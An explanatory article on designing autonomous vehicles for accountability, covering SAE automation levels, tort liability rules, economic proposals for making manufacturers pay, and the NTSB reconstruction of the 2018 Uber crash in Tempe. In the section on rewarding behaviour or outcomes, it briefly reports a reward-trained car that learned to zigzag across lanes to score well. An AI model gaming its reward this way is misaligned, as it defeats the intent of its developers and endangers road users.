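# Designing autonomous vehicles for accountability: liability, crash records and safety

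## Who answers for a crash when software is driving

Designing automated vehicles for accountability means building them, and writing the laws that govern them, so that investigators can find out what happened in a crash and a particular person or company has to answer for it. It draws on vehicle engineering, accident investigation and tort law, under which injured people claim compensation. The work has grown more pressing as driverless cars have moved into ordinary traffic. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla were all expanding their robotaxi services in September 2026, as Hively reported in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), and some riders had been through crashes. DeGeurin's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (2026) describes police and state officials still working out how to punish the companies for their cars' offences. That summer a Waymo carrying two passengers reportedly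 drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco. In the spring as many as five of the company's cars had blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin.

### What goes missing with the driver

Suppose a driver turning left hits a cyclist. The driver is usually still at the scene, where a police officer can ask her what she saw and whether she was looking at her phone. If the case goes to court, the cyclist's lawyer can ask her the same questions under oath. The court will judge her conduct, so the cyclist knows whom to sue, and because most places require drivers to carry insurance, there is usually money to pay the claim. Proving fault also costs fairly little, because anyone can talk to bystanders or photograph the skid marks, and a juror who drives can tell good driving from bad without much help.

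If software makes the turn in an empty car, there is no driver to remember the approach to the junction, and the only record of it is the data that engineers chose to have the car save. People at several companies made the choices that led to the collision, some of them years earlier. The cyclist can still photograph the skid marks, but the best evidence of why the car turned is stored on computers that the likely defendant controls, in formats that its own engineers read most easily.

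ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a technical report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a young girl, Molly, who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The problem is to decide what data should exist about such a crash. Researchers surveyed the public about three things a vehicle might do after a collision, taken from the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic: stop, call the police and record the scene. The great majority of respondents believed that automated vehicles would do all three. Vehicles of the time could not fully do so, and possibly no rule required them to. Respondents also said they would pay for the equipment, though less readily than they said they wanted it. The ITU takes that gap as a hint that the market alone would not supply the equipment, but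 answers to a hypothetical question about money are weak evidence. The mistaken belief about what vehicles would do may matter more, because people who assume that a recording will exist have little reason to press for one.

Even with a recording, fault is hard to assign because so many companies are involved. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, point out that perceiving the road, planning a path and controlling the vehicle all depend on different contributors, which can leave gaps where nobody is clearly responsible. Participants at a Singapore Academy of Law (2026) roundtable of 16 lawyers observed that a crash can often be attributed to the technology in general, but that it is usually very hard to show that defective software was the exact cause. The personal injury lawyers among them thought victims should not have to show this. They wanted the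 victim to claim against one insured company, preferably the fleet operator, and the suppliers to settle the rest among themselves afterwards.

That would settle whom the victim can sue, but not what caused the crash. The fleet operator and the software supplier would still need records to divide the cost between them, and engineers would still need them to fix the fault.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

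Who had to watch the road depends on what kind of system was on. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and sets out six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 a feature either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while a human supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a human must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, needs no human to take over within the area and conditions it is built for, and a Level 5 system can drive everywhere. Levels 1 and 2 are classed as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS).

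Liability depends largely on whether the feature in use was at Level 2 or below, or at Level 3 or above. According to SAE's chart for the public (2022), "you are driving" when driver assistance is on, even with your feet off the pedals, and "you are not driving" when an ADS is on, even in the driver's seat. The level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can cross the line between Levels 2 and 3 several times on a single trip, and an investigator has to establish which side it was on at the time of impact. The human's role depends on the system's design, whatever the human is actually doing. On SAE's account, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

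SAE's levels of driving automation do not bind a court. An older SAE summary, *Automated driving*, described them as "technical rather than legal", and a judge may well decide that a company which encouraged drivers to relax shares the fault for their inattention. Level 3 raises a separate problem because it relies on a human to take over when asked. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a role is appropriate only if the person who holds it can carry it out, and they cite instant human takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an unrealistic expectation. If the takeover request came one second before impact, calling the human the driver for that second does very little to settle who was responsible for the crash.

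### Accountability, causation and blame

In everyday speech, accountability can mean almost any kind of good conduct, but Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens studies public administration and had European officials in mind, but the definition applies fairly easily to a car company because the actor can be an organisation and the forum can be a court.

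This definition requires more than transparency, which Bovens regards as only a precondition of accountability. A company that posts its own crash statistics online is transparent, but no specific forum has to examine them. Consequences need only be possible, so a company that explains itself to a regulator and is cleared has still given an account. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens mentions ombudsmen, who can expose a failing but often cannot penalise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is in a similar position, since it investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

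Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts often avoid this problem by treating the organisation as the actor and leaving it to deal with its own staff. The Singapore lawyers' proposal takes a similar approach to a whole supply chain.

Accountability is easy to confuse with several related ideas, which Porter and colleagues separate using a scheme they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose an ADS brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a badly parked van.

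*Causation* is the widest of these ideas. The late braking, the van and the pedestrian's step are all causes. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Most crashes have many causes in that sense.

*Role responsibility* concerns tasks and duties. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility in safety-critical AI, describes driving as the ADS's task. The company's safety engineers had to check that the ADS could brake in time, and the company had legal duties.

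*Blame*, or moral responsibility, requires an agent who could have chosen otherwise. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but the people in a company can be, and the company can be too, in a derived sense.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, the ADS cannot be liable, and any claim must be made against a human or a company. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability but not sufficient, so the owner of the van may have helped cause the collision and still owe nothing.

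So a crash record can be excellent evidence of what caused a crash without settling who is liable. Liability also depends on the legal rule, and different rules require different evidence.

### The rules that decide who pays

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a text message and hits a stationary car is negligent. When the defendant is a software developer, the injured person has to show what a careful developer would have done and how this one fell short. The company holds most of the evidence, such as test results, records of earlier failures and internal warnings.

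Under strict liability, a robotaxi company would pay for a pedestrian's broken leg even if it had tested its cars as thoroughly as anyone could. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) describes this as liability that legal systems assign regardless of moral agency, which is why a company can owe money for a crash that is nobody's fault. Some manufacturers have volunteered for something similar. The paper notes that Volvo promised to take full liability for its self-driving cars. It also reports a concern that holding companies liable for what their AI does might promote safety in the short term but hurt innovation and adoption in the long run.

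The Singapore roundtable shows how hard these two rules are to keep apart in practice. Its personal injury lawyers wanted a victim to have to prove only that the vehicle caused the injury, which sounds like strict liability. Yet they also wanted to keep the existing fault-based system, and they rejected no-fault compensation because they expected fraudulent claims, careless behaviour and unsustainable insurance costs. They may have meant that fault would still matter when the companies divided the cost, but the submission does not explain how the two positions fit together.

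A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. For example, a car model has a design defect if every car fails to detect parked fire engines at night because the maker left out a sensor. If only one car fails because a worker wired its sensor wrongly, that is a manufacturing defect. Courts in many US states test for a design defect by asking whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. This test brings back the need for engineering evidence and much of the inquiry into the maker's care that strict liability was supposed to remove.

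Comparative fault divides the loss according to each party's share of the fault. If a pedestrian who crossed against the light bears 30 per cent of the fault for an injury worth $1 million, the company whose car struck her pays $700,000. Courts can divide fault between a human driver and a manufacturer in the same way, so a small fact, such as a log entry showing that the driver had a foot on the accelerator, can greatly change how much each of them pays.

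Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish bad conduct and discourage others from it. A manufacturer might have to pay them if it learned from its own tests that its cars misread stop signs and sold the cars anyway. The decisive evidence is usually about what the company knew and when, which a recorder in the car will not capture.

### What the recorders are for

Two devices supply much of the evidence from the vehicle itself. An event data recorder (EDR) keeps a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash so that investigators can reconstruct how the vehicle moved. That reconstruction was usually enough when only a human could have been driving.

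When a car has automated driving, an event data recorder (EDR) often can't establish who is responsible for a crash. For example, an EDR may show that a car hit a barrier at 60 kilometres an hour without braking. The same data points to inattention or illness if a human was driving, but to the manufacturer if an automated driving system (ADS) was. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) helps distinguish these cases by logging whether the system or the human was driving and what the system did around a safety event, including any takeover request. Regulators differ over what each device must contain.

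Neither device necessarily records why the software acted as it did. For the Molly case, Omeiza and colleagues want an account of what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. Such an account requires much more than a record of speed and a mode switch, and much of the information may exist only in the manufacturer's data. They also mention a proposal for a "black box" modeled on an aircraft's flight recorder, and a call from the NTSB for better event recording in autonomous vehicles.

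### Two aims, and where they conflict

One of the two aims of traceable records is to improve safety before deployment. A manufacturer that expects to pay for preventable harm has a reason to prevent it, and economists have tried to work out how large the payment must be. Bovens argues that accountability judges past conduct but also influences future conduct, because those who expect a bad verdict change what they do in advance. A car company's expectation of having to pay is only as strong as a victim's chance of proving a case, which depends heavily on the records.

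The other aim is to help investigators find the causes of a crash so that engineers can remove them, whether or not anyone was at fault. The ITU adds a statistical purpose, because nobody can tell whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers without reliable data on where, why and how often they collide.

Assigning liability can conflict with preventing crashes. A company that fears liability may record less, or disclose less of what it has recorded, leaving investigators without the evidence they need to prevent the next crash. The ITU expects some developers to resist sharing data on grounds of commercial sensitivity, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that motive from fear of a lawsuit. Good records can also clear a company, so one that is confident in its system has reason to keep them. Companies with the weakest systems should therefore be the most tempted to record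 little.

The other conflict is with privacy. Records detailed enough to assign fault can also be used to track people. Omeiza and colleagues note that anyone who tracks an autonomous vehicle learns where its passenger is, her usual routes and what time of day she travels. To show whether a human was paying attention, a manufacturer may want a camera pointed at her face, and the car's exterior cameras film bystanders, who never chose to use the car. A recorder that keeps only the seconds around a collision limits the intrusion. But the ITU would also like data on near misses, and collecting it requires monitoring, and sometimes recording, trips without a collision.

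## Economic proposals for making manufacturers pay

Economists treat liability as a price on crashes. A company will spend money on prevention until preventing more crashes would cost more than paying for them. It pays after a crash, but liability has to affect safety much earlier, when engineers choose the sensors and managers decide how long to test.

### The Hand test and the value of a trace

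Economic proposals usually start from a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under the test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so in practice the test compares the burden of the precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

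In an invented example, a sensor upgrade costs $200 per vehicle and cuts the average number of crashes a car causes over its lifetime from 0.020 to 0.012. If each crash does $50,000 of harm, expected harm falls from $1,000 to $600 per vehicle. The upgrade passes the Hand test because it costs less than the $400 of harm it is expected to prevent, and a maker that had to pay for every crash would buy it without being told to.

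Now suppose that investigators can trace only 40 per cent of these crashes to the maker, because in the others the log is missing or nobody can show whether the software was driving. Fitting the upgrade then cuts the maker's expected payments from $400 to $240. That saving of $160 is less than the $200 the upgrade costs, so the maker leaves it out. If t is the share of crashes that investigators can trace, the upgrade saves the maker t × $400, so the maker buys it only when t is above 50 per cent. A recorder prevents no crash by itself, but one that raised t from 40 to 60 per cent would make the car safer by giving the maker a reason to fit the upgrade.

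The maker has no reason to install that recorder voluntarily. At 40 per cent, without the upgrade, it expects to pay $400 per vehicle in damages. At 60 per cent, it would buy the upgrade for $200 and expect to pay $360 in damages, for a total of $560. Before the cost of the recorder, society would be $200 better off and the maker $160 worse off. This is a fairly strong argument for requiring recorders by law.

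Courts could also raise the damages without changing the records. If they multiply each award by 1/0.4, or 2.5, the maker pays $125,000 for each traced crash. Its expected saving from the upgrade becomes 0.4 × 2.5 × $400, which is the full $400. Punitive damages, such as the $200 million a jury awarded against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, can partly make up for untraced crashes, though juries don't generally set them with those crashes in mind.

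To set the multiplier correctly, a court must know what share of crashes is traced to the maker, and untraced crashes are hard to count. If the true share were 40 per cent but the court guessed 20 per cent and multiplied damages by five, the maker would save $800 by preventing $400 of harm, so it would overspend on safety. Better records reduce the correction that courts need to make, which leaves less room for error.

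All of this assumes strict liability, where the maker pays for every traced crash. Under negligence, the saving from the upgrade depends on which crashes a careless maker has to pay for. If it owed damages for all its traced crashes, fitting the upgrade would save it the whole $400, and it would do so even at 40 per cent. But a claimant normally has to show that the missing upgrade caused the crash, which brings the saving back to $160. This also makes the claimant's task harder, because they have to show from the records what a better sensor would have changed.

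### Shavell's payment to the state

Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that even perfect crash records would leave a gap in liability. In his model, all vehicles are fully autonomous and every accident involves two of them. Each side loses $25,000, for a total of $50,000.

Under ordinary strict liability, the maker of A's car pays B $25,000 and the maker of B's car pays A $25,000. In the model, each maker recovers its expected payments from its own customers through a fee per mile. A is therefore fully compensated for A's own loss but pays for B's through the fee. With no liability at all, A would receive and owe nothing but bear A's own $25,000 loss, so A's total cost would be the same.

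| Rule | A's own loss, borne by A | Payment for B's loss, passed on to A | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Ordinary strict liability | $0 | $25,000, to B | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000, to the state | $50,000 |

Shavell illustrates this effect on safety with a car that has $1,000 of extra safety equipment. A and B encounter each other 50 times a year, and the equipment cuts the chance of an accident at each encounter from 0.3 to 0.25 per cent. The result is 0.025 fewer accidents, which at $50,000 of harm per accident prevents $1,250 of harm, more than the equipment costs. But A bears only $25,000 of the harm from each accident, so A would save only $625 and buys the car without the equipment. A also travels too much. An extra 1,000 miles causes 0.015 accidents and $750 of harm, of which A bears $375, so A will make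 the trips even if they are worth only $500.

Shavell would keep the maker's payment but send it to the state. A's maker would pay the state $25,000 for B's loss and A would bear A's own $25,000 loss, so the equipment would save A the full $1,250. The same holds for B. Together the two sides would bear $100,000 for an accident that did $50,000 of harm. Shavell defends this seemingly excessive total on the grounds that A and B are strangers who choose their cars separately. Each could have prevented the whole loss, so each has to take the whole loss into account when choosing.

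The paper claims that strict liability for manufacturers achieves nothing. Shavell argues that even without liability, buyers want protection from their own $25,000 losses and manufacturers compete to supply it. He assumes that buyers know how safe each car is, which seems doubtful when a manufacturer can change the software overnight. If buyers can't tell a safe car from a dangerous one, the market pressure disappears, and ordinary strict liability would do real good even though it makes manufacturers pay only half the loss.

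The model also leaves out rented vehicles, while the driverless cars now carrying passengers are mostly robotaxis in company fleets. When two cars from one fleet collide, ordinary strict liability already puts both losses on the same company. When a car hits a pedestrian, nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian, so a company that pays for that harm bears almost the whole loss. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's own carelessness, may work tolerably well in such cases. His rule matters most for crashes between automated cars with different owners.

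Under Shavell's rule, victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which he thinks is a cheaper source of compensation than a lawsuit. A harder problem is that the rule encourages people to conceal crashes. People now report crashes partly to get compensation, but under the rule the two sides would together save $50,000 by keeping quiet. Shavell expects the state to learn of accidents from the electronic systems that track the cars, and to make reporting compulsory. His rule needs very little evidence about fault, but it fails without records that neither side can suppress. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2025), in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, call the rule "somewhat unrealistic" but agree that, in theory, it gets both safety and mileage right.

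### Rules that pay the victim

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a plan called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, under which makers of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles would pay assessments into a fund. The fund would compensate anyone who suffered a bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle, covering medical costs, lost wages and a scheduled amount for substantial pain and suffering. Claimants would not have to prove a defect, but they would lose the right to sue the maker, even if the brakes failed. The fund could refuse to pay for injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update, but it would have to prove the negligence.

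Abraham and Rabin's best argument for the fund is that it avoids disputes over whether a vehicle had a "defect". They expect the search for a safer alternative design to become close to meaningless for software that keeps changing as it learns from road data, and they expect experts' arguments about it to be expensive.

Abraham and Rabin's proposal would also charge makers for accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Suppose two cars collide because one car's radio link to nearby vehicles failed. Under conventional law, the maker of the car whose radio worked might not be liable. The proposal would charge that maker for injuries to the passengers in its own car, to give it a reason to find ways to cope with other cars' failures.

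The plan would start only when a quarter of all vehicles registered in the United States were at Level 4 or 5, and robotaxis are far below that share. It leaves out Level 3 because working out whether the human or the system caused each crash would be "a game not worth the candle". A recorder such as a DSSAD weakens that objection by logging whether the human or the system was driving, though it can't settle whether the human had enough time to respond to a takeover request.

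The incentive also depends on how the fund sets its assessments. If every maker paid the same amount per car, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. To avoid this, the fund would need data on whose cars crashed, how often and how badly, but not on why.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, proposed in 2017 to keep product liability but judge designs against a numerical safety standard. As Abraham and Rabin describe the proposal, a maker would be protected from design defect claims if premarket testing showed its vehicle to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones, and if it warned consumers about the remaining risks. The main attraction is that a maker would know before launch what it had to achieve. It would also be pushed to improve safety before deployment, when changes are cheapest. A court can also check aggregate test results much more easily than judge the code behind a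 single crash.

Abraham and Rabin think the standard is too low. If automation cut accidents by 80 to 90 per cent, as forecasts at the time suggested, a cut of half would be easy to achieve. They add that product law has never excused a design merely because the product it replaced was worse. A chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld meant the comparison with conventional cars for a transitional period only, which partly answers the objection. But a maker that had already passed the test would save nothing in damages by fitting the $200 upgrade. A car could also be twice as safe on average and still have a specific, fixable fault, such as regularly failing to detect cyclists at dusk.

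William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, would rather build on ordinary negligence law. They propose treating the system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and holding the manufacturer liable for any breach. If the vehicle hit a pedestrian for whom a careful human would have stopped, the manufacturer would be liable, whatever went wrong in the software.

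The main argument for this rule is that it makes a claim cheaper to prove. A claimant could rely on speeds, positions and the colour of the traffic light, as in any other collision, and would not need an expert to analyse the software. That matters for small claims, such as for a broken wrist, where the engineering evidence could easily cost more than the claim is worth. The rule is weaker for crashes that no careful human could have avoided but that a machine with radar and faster reactions could. The maker would not be liable for those crashes, so it saves nothing by preventing them.

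Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, thinks courts can resolve much of the liability question with existing negligence law. On Soh's reading, liability for motor accidents has always followed control, which in law means influence over a risk. An employer, for example, controls an employee without directing each movement. In the same sense, a manufacturer, a software developer, a fleet operator and sometimes the owner can each control the risk an automated vehicle poses. This answers the complaint that traffic law has nobody to hold responsible once there is no driver. But spreading control along the supply chain brings back the problem of many hands, so records that separate one company's contribution from another's become more important.

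### A game between the lawmaker, the maker and the driver

Shavell's model includes only automated cars, and Abraham and Rabin's fund would begin only once there are a great many of them. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models the long period when automated and human-driven cars share the road, as a game in which the players move in order. A lawmaker first decides how strictly to judge human drivers relative to automated vehicles, aiming to minimise the total cost of precautions and crashes. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, weighing their cost against its share of the crash losses. Human drivers move last, each choosing how much care to take by weighing the effort against their own share of the losses.

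When an automated car and a human driver collide, they divide the loss by a formula:

Maker's share = (σ_A / c_A) ÷ (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H)

Here c is the care that each side took and σ is the legal standard of care for that side, with the subscripts A for the automated car and H for the human driver. If the standards are equal and the car took twice as much care as the driver, the maker pays one third and the driver two thirds. If the lawmaker then halves the standard for humans, each pays half. The lawmaker's only decision is the ratio of the two standards, σ_H / σ_A.

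In the baseline simulation, the standards are equal, and human drivers take less care around automated cars than around each other. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else bears part of the consequences. As the automated share of traffic grows towards 70 per cent, the manufacturer buys better sensors and human drivers take even less care. Beyond 70 per cent, both trends reverse slightly, because there are so few human drivers its cars could hit that the manufacturer gains more by spending less on sensors.

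Crashes between automated and human-driven cars are most frequent when each type makes up about half of traffic, largely because the two types then meet most often. If automated cars make up a share p of traffic, mixed encounters are 2p(1 − p) of the total, which is highest at one half. But the overall crash rate keeps falling as the automated share rises, so in the baseline, human carelessness offsets only part of the safety gain.

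That result doesn't hold under every assumption. When the weight that the manufacturer puts on sensor costs rose from 0.125 to 0.67, the automated cars became less careful than the human drivers, and adding more automated cars made the roads more dangerous until they made up about 40 per cent of traffic. When automated cars had separate lanes, the manufacturer bought worse sensors because the cars could no longer hit human drivers. The total crash rate was then higher than in mixed traffic when automated cars made up less than about 60 per cent of the total.

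In the simulations, the best liability rule is stricter with human drivers while they are the majority, and stricter with automated cars once those pass 50 per cent. It is only a small improvement over treating both alike. While humans are the majority, it even raises the crash rate slightly, because the lawmaker in the model minimises total cost, including the cost of sensors, and accepts a few more crashes if precautions become cheaper.

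These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are no use as forecasts. Di, Chen and Talley chose the cost functions themselves, partly so that the game would have a single solution. Their drivers always know whether the other car is automated, and never carry relaxed habits from one kind of encounter into the other. The model has little connection to real data. For humans they use 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents from a study of 109 drivers, and for Waymo they use 25 collisions in 9,359 disengagements (when a human took over from the system), which are a different kind of event. The paper also gives the human rate as 0.08, but the correct figure is 0.008. The earlier work they cite on how drivers and pedestrians respond to automated cars also relies on game theory. The model can only show why people might drive less carefully around robotaxis, and observation is needed to find out whether they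 do.

### Rewarding behaviour or rewarding outcomes

Liability puts pressure on a company, which then has to turn that pressure into changes in how its software drives. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser compare the company to an employer who can't watch an employee all day, a problem economists study in agency theory. The employer can monitor what the employee does or pay for results.

Developers can likewise target behaviour or outcomes when they train driving software. In imitation learning, the software learns to copy good human driving behaviour from recordings. In reinforcement learning, it receives a score for outcomes, such as arriving quickly without a collision, and finds its own way of scoring well. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser suggest training on behaviour where the right conduct is easy to specify in advance, as at a stop sign. Training on outcomes suits tasks such as merging, where it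 is hard to write down what to do but easy to tell whether it worked.

A car trained only to imitate may do badly in situations that the recordings didn't contain. A car trained on results can earn a high score in ways that nobody intended. In one experiment, a car that was meant to regulate the speed of traffic learned to zigzag across the lanes. Combining the two methods seems to help. Waymo researchers added a penalty for unsafe outcomes to imitation learning and reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38 per cent.

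Developers can include the cost of liability in the score to discourage the car from overtaking on a narrow road to save a few seconds. But the car will still overtake if the other terms in the score outweigh that cost. The traceability problem could also make the cost too low. If only 40 per cent of crashes were traced, a maker that priced each crash at what it expected to pay would enter $20,000 for a crash that did $50,000 of harm. The score would then give other people's injuries less than half the weight it should.

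The law makes a similar distinction, since courts judge behaviour under negligence and outcomes under strict liability. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser note that decisions learned from outcomes are harder to interpret. If so, courts applying negligence would struggle most with software that learns this way, which favours strict liability for it. They don't offer a formula for combining the two approaches, and they concede that agency theory has few general results on the best mix. They recommend that vehicles log sensor inputs, actions and internal states, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision however the software learned to make it.

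### Where the incentives can go wrong

Negligence liability leads makers to take the right amount of care only if they respond rationally to the law and courts weigh costs and benefits accurately. Kyle Logue, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, doubts that courts can. If courts demand too much, makers overspend, sometimes on features whose main value is to impress a jury. Makers underspend if courts defer to industry custom, which tends to lag behind what is possible. Shavell adds that courts will not know about many of the relevant decisions, such as whether sensors ought to detect black ice.

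Strict liability avoids much of this problem because the manufacturer does the Hand calculation itself, weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, and uses its own information to do so. Courts can still get causation and damages wrong. If they regularly valued injuries at half their true cost, they would weaken the manufacturer's incentive to prevent crashes as much as a recorder that missed half the crashes would.

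Over-deterrence is a more serious worry because the technology may save lives. A manufacturer pays for the crashes its cars cause but collects nothing for the crashes they prevent. If fear of lawsuits delays a safer car by five years, people die in the cars it would have replaced. Abraham and Rabin reply that the likely profits are large enough to outweigh this deterrent, and that payments into a fund would be steadier than the threat of conventional lawsuits. Their point about steadier payments is reasonable, but they offer no figures to support their prediction about profits.

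Logue's better answer is to make manufacturers pay for the crashes of all new cars, including those that humans drive. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a human-driven car does $2,000 of harm over its life and an automated one does $600. At present, health insurers and taxpayers absorb much of the $2,000. If only the automated car's maker had to pay in full, the automated car's price would rise by $600 and the more dangerous car would look misleadingly cheap. If both makers paid in full, the automated car's price would rise by $1,400 less than the other's. Logue would limit compensation to economic losses and expects the prices of most new cars to rise. The plan would be politically difficult because it would replace all of American car accident law to correct the price of one kind of car.

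The simulations by Di, Chen and Talley contain a result that also seems to count against over-deterrence. In one version, crashes frighten the public and reduce the market share of automated cars. Automated cars then took 36 per cent of the market under a rule five times stricter on them than on humans, and 28 per cent under a rule five times stricter on humans. The stricter rule on automated cars made them safer, which reassured buyers. But the researchers made market share depend on crash losses alone, so the simulation excluded the two ways in which over-deterrence is supposed to happen, which are higher prices driving buyers away and the manufacturer leaving the market. Evidence from a real industry would be more useful, and the nearest comes from a study of what happened after the United States cut the liability of aircraft makers.

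None of these incentives works on a company that can't pay. A start-up with $10 million has little reason to distinguish between a risk of $10 million in damages and a risk of $100 million, since either would bankrupt it. A damages multiplier makes this worse because it concentrates damages in fewer, larger awards. Logue would enforce contracts that divide the cost along the supply chain, but only if they don't leave it with a company that is insolvent or has too little money to pay. Lawmakers could also require insurance before a car goes on the road, or collect money in advance, as Abraham and Rabin's fund would. Either would protect victims if a company failed. To encourage safety as well, the premium or levy has to be higher for riskier cars, and an insurer can only price that risk if it has good data on how each maker's cars behave.

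If human drivers do relax around automated cars, a rule that always makes the manufacturer pay will encourage them. Comparative fault is the obvious remedy, and in the simulations a stricter standard for human drivers did make them more careful. It also let the manufacturer use cheaper sensors, so the lawmaker was partly trading the manufacturer's care for the drivers'. Shavell's rule avoids this trade-off because he would apply it to human drivers too, and each side would face the whole loss. Logue points to insurers, some of which already adjust premiums according to how a customer brakes and corners. Automated cars may also make carelessness easier to prove. A robotaxi's cameras can record a driver who cuts in front of it, although the footage belongs to a company that can choose whether to volunteer it.

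## The 2018 Uber crash: deciding from causes what to record

The economic proposals require someone to trace crashes to their causes, and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how many different records that can take. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own ADS killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. She was the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. Because the car was a test vehicle, it recorded far more than an ordinary car does, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

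### The last 5.6 seconds

Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes when the car approached Herzberg at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Radar detected her first, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
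|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
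| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg at about 350 feet, but two features of the software wasted most of the time this gave the car to react. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary while she walked steadily across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

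Once the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber included the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, although no sound alerted her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the limits Uber had set. It could no longer do so, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make a collision less severe.

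The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched them off whenever the ADS was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo had fixed the incompatibility by the time testing resumed nine months later. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk after the crash. Its brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

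### Which record showed what

The timeline in the table comes from the ADS's logs, which Uber gave the NTSB along with a playback of the sensor data. Volvo's factory-fitted modules recorded only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. Their data on the car's motion matched Uber's, which was a useful check, but the module that logs Volvo's safety systems recorded nothing about them because those systems were off. The factory records alone would have shown investigators how fast the car was going and that nobody braked in time, but not the changing classifications or the one-second pause.

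A camera facing Vasquez showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The footage did not show what she was looking at. Tempe police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

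The video of the road was less reliable. Herzberg appears on it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly along the road and could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The police knew to look for the officer, but the NTSB's investigators also found the road much better lit than the video suggests. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

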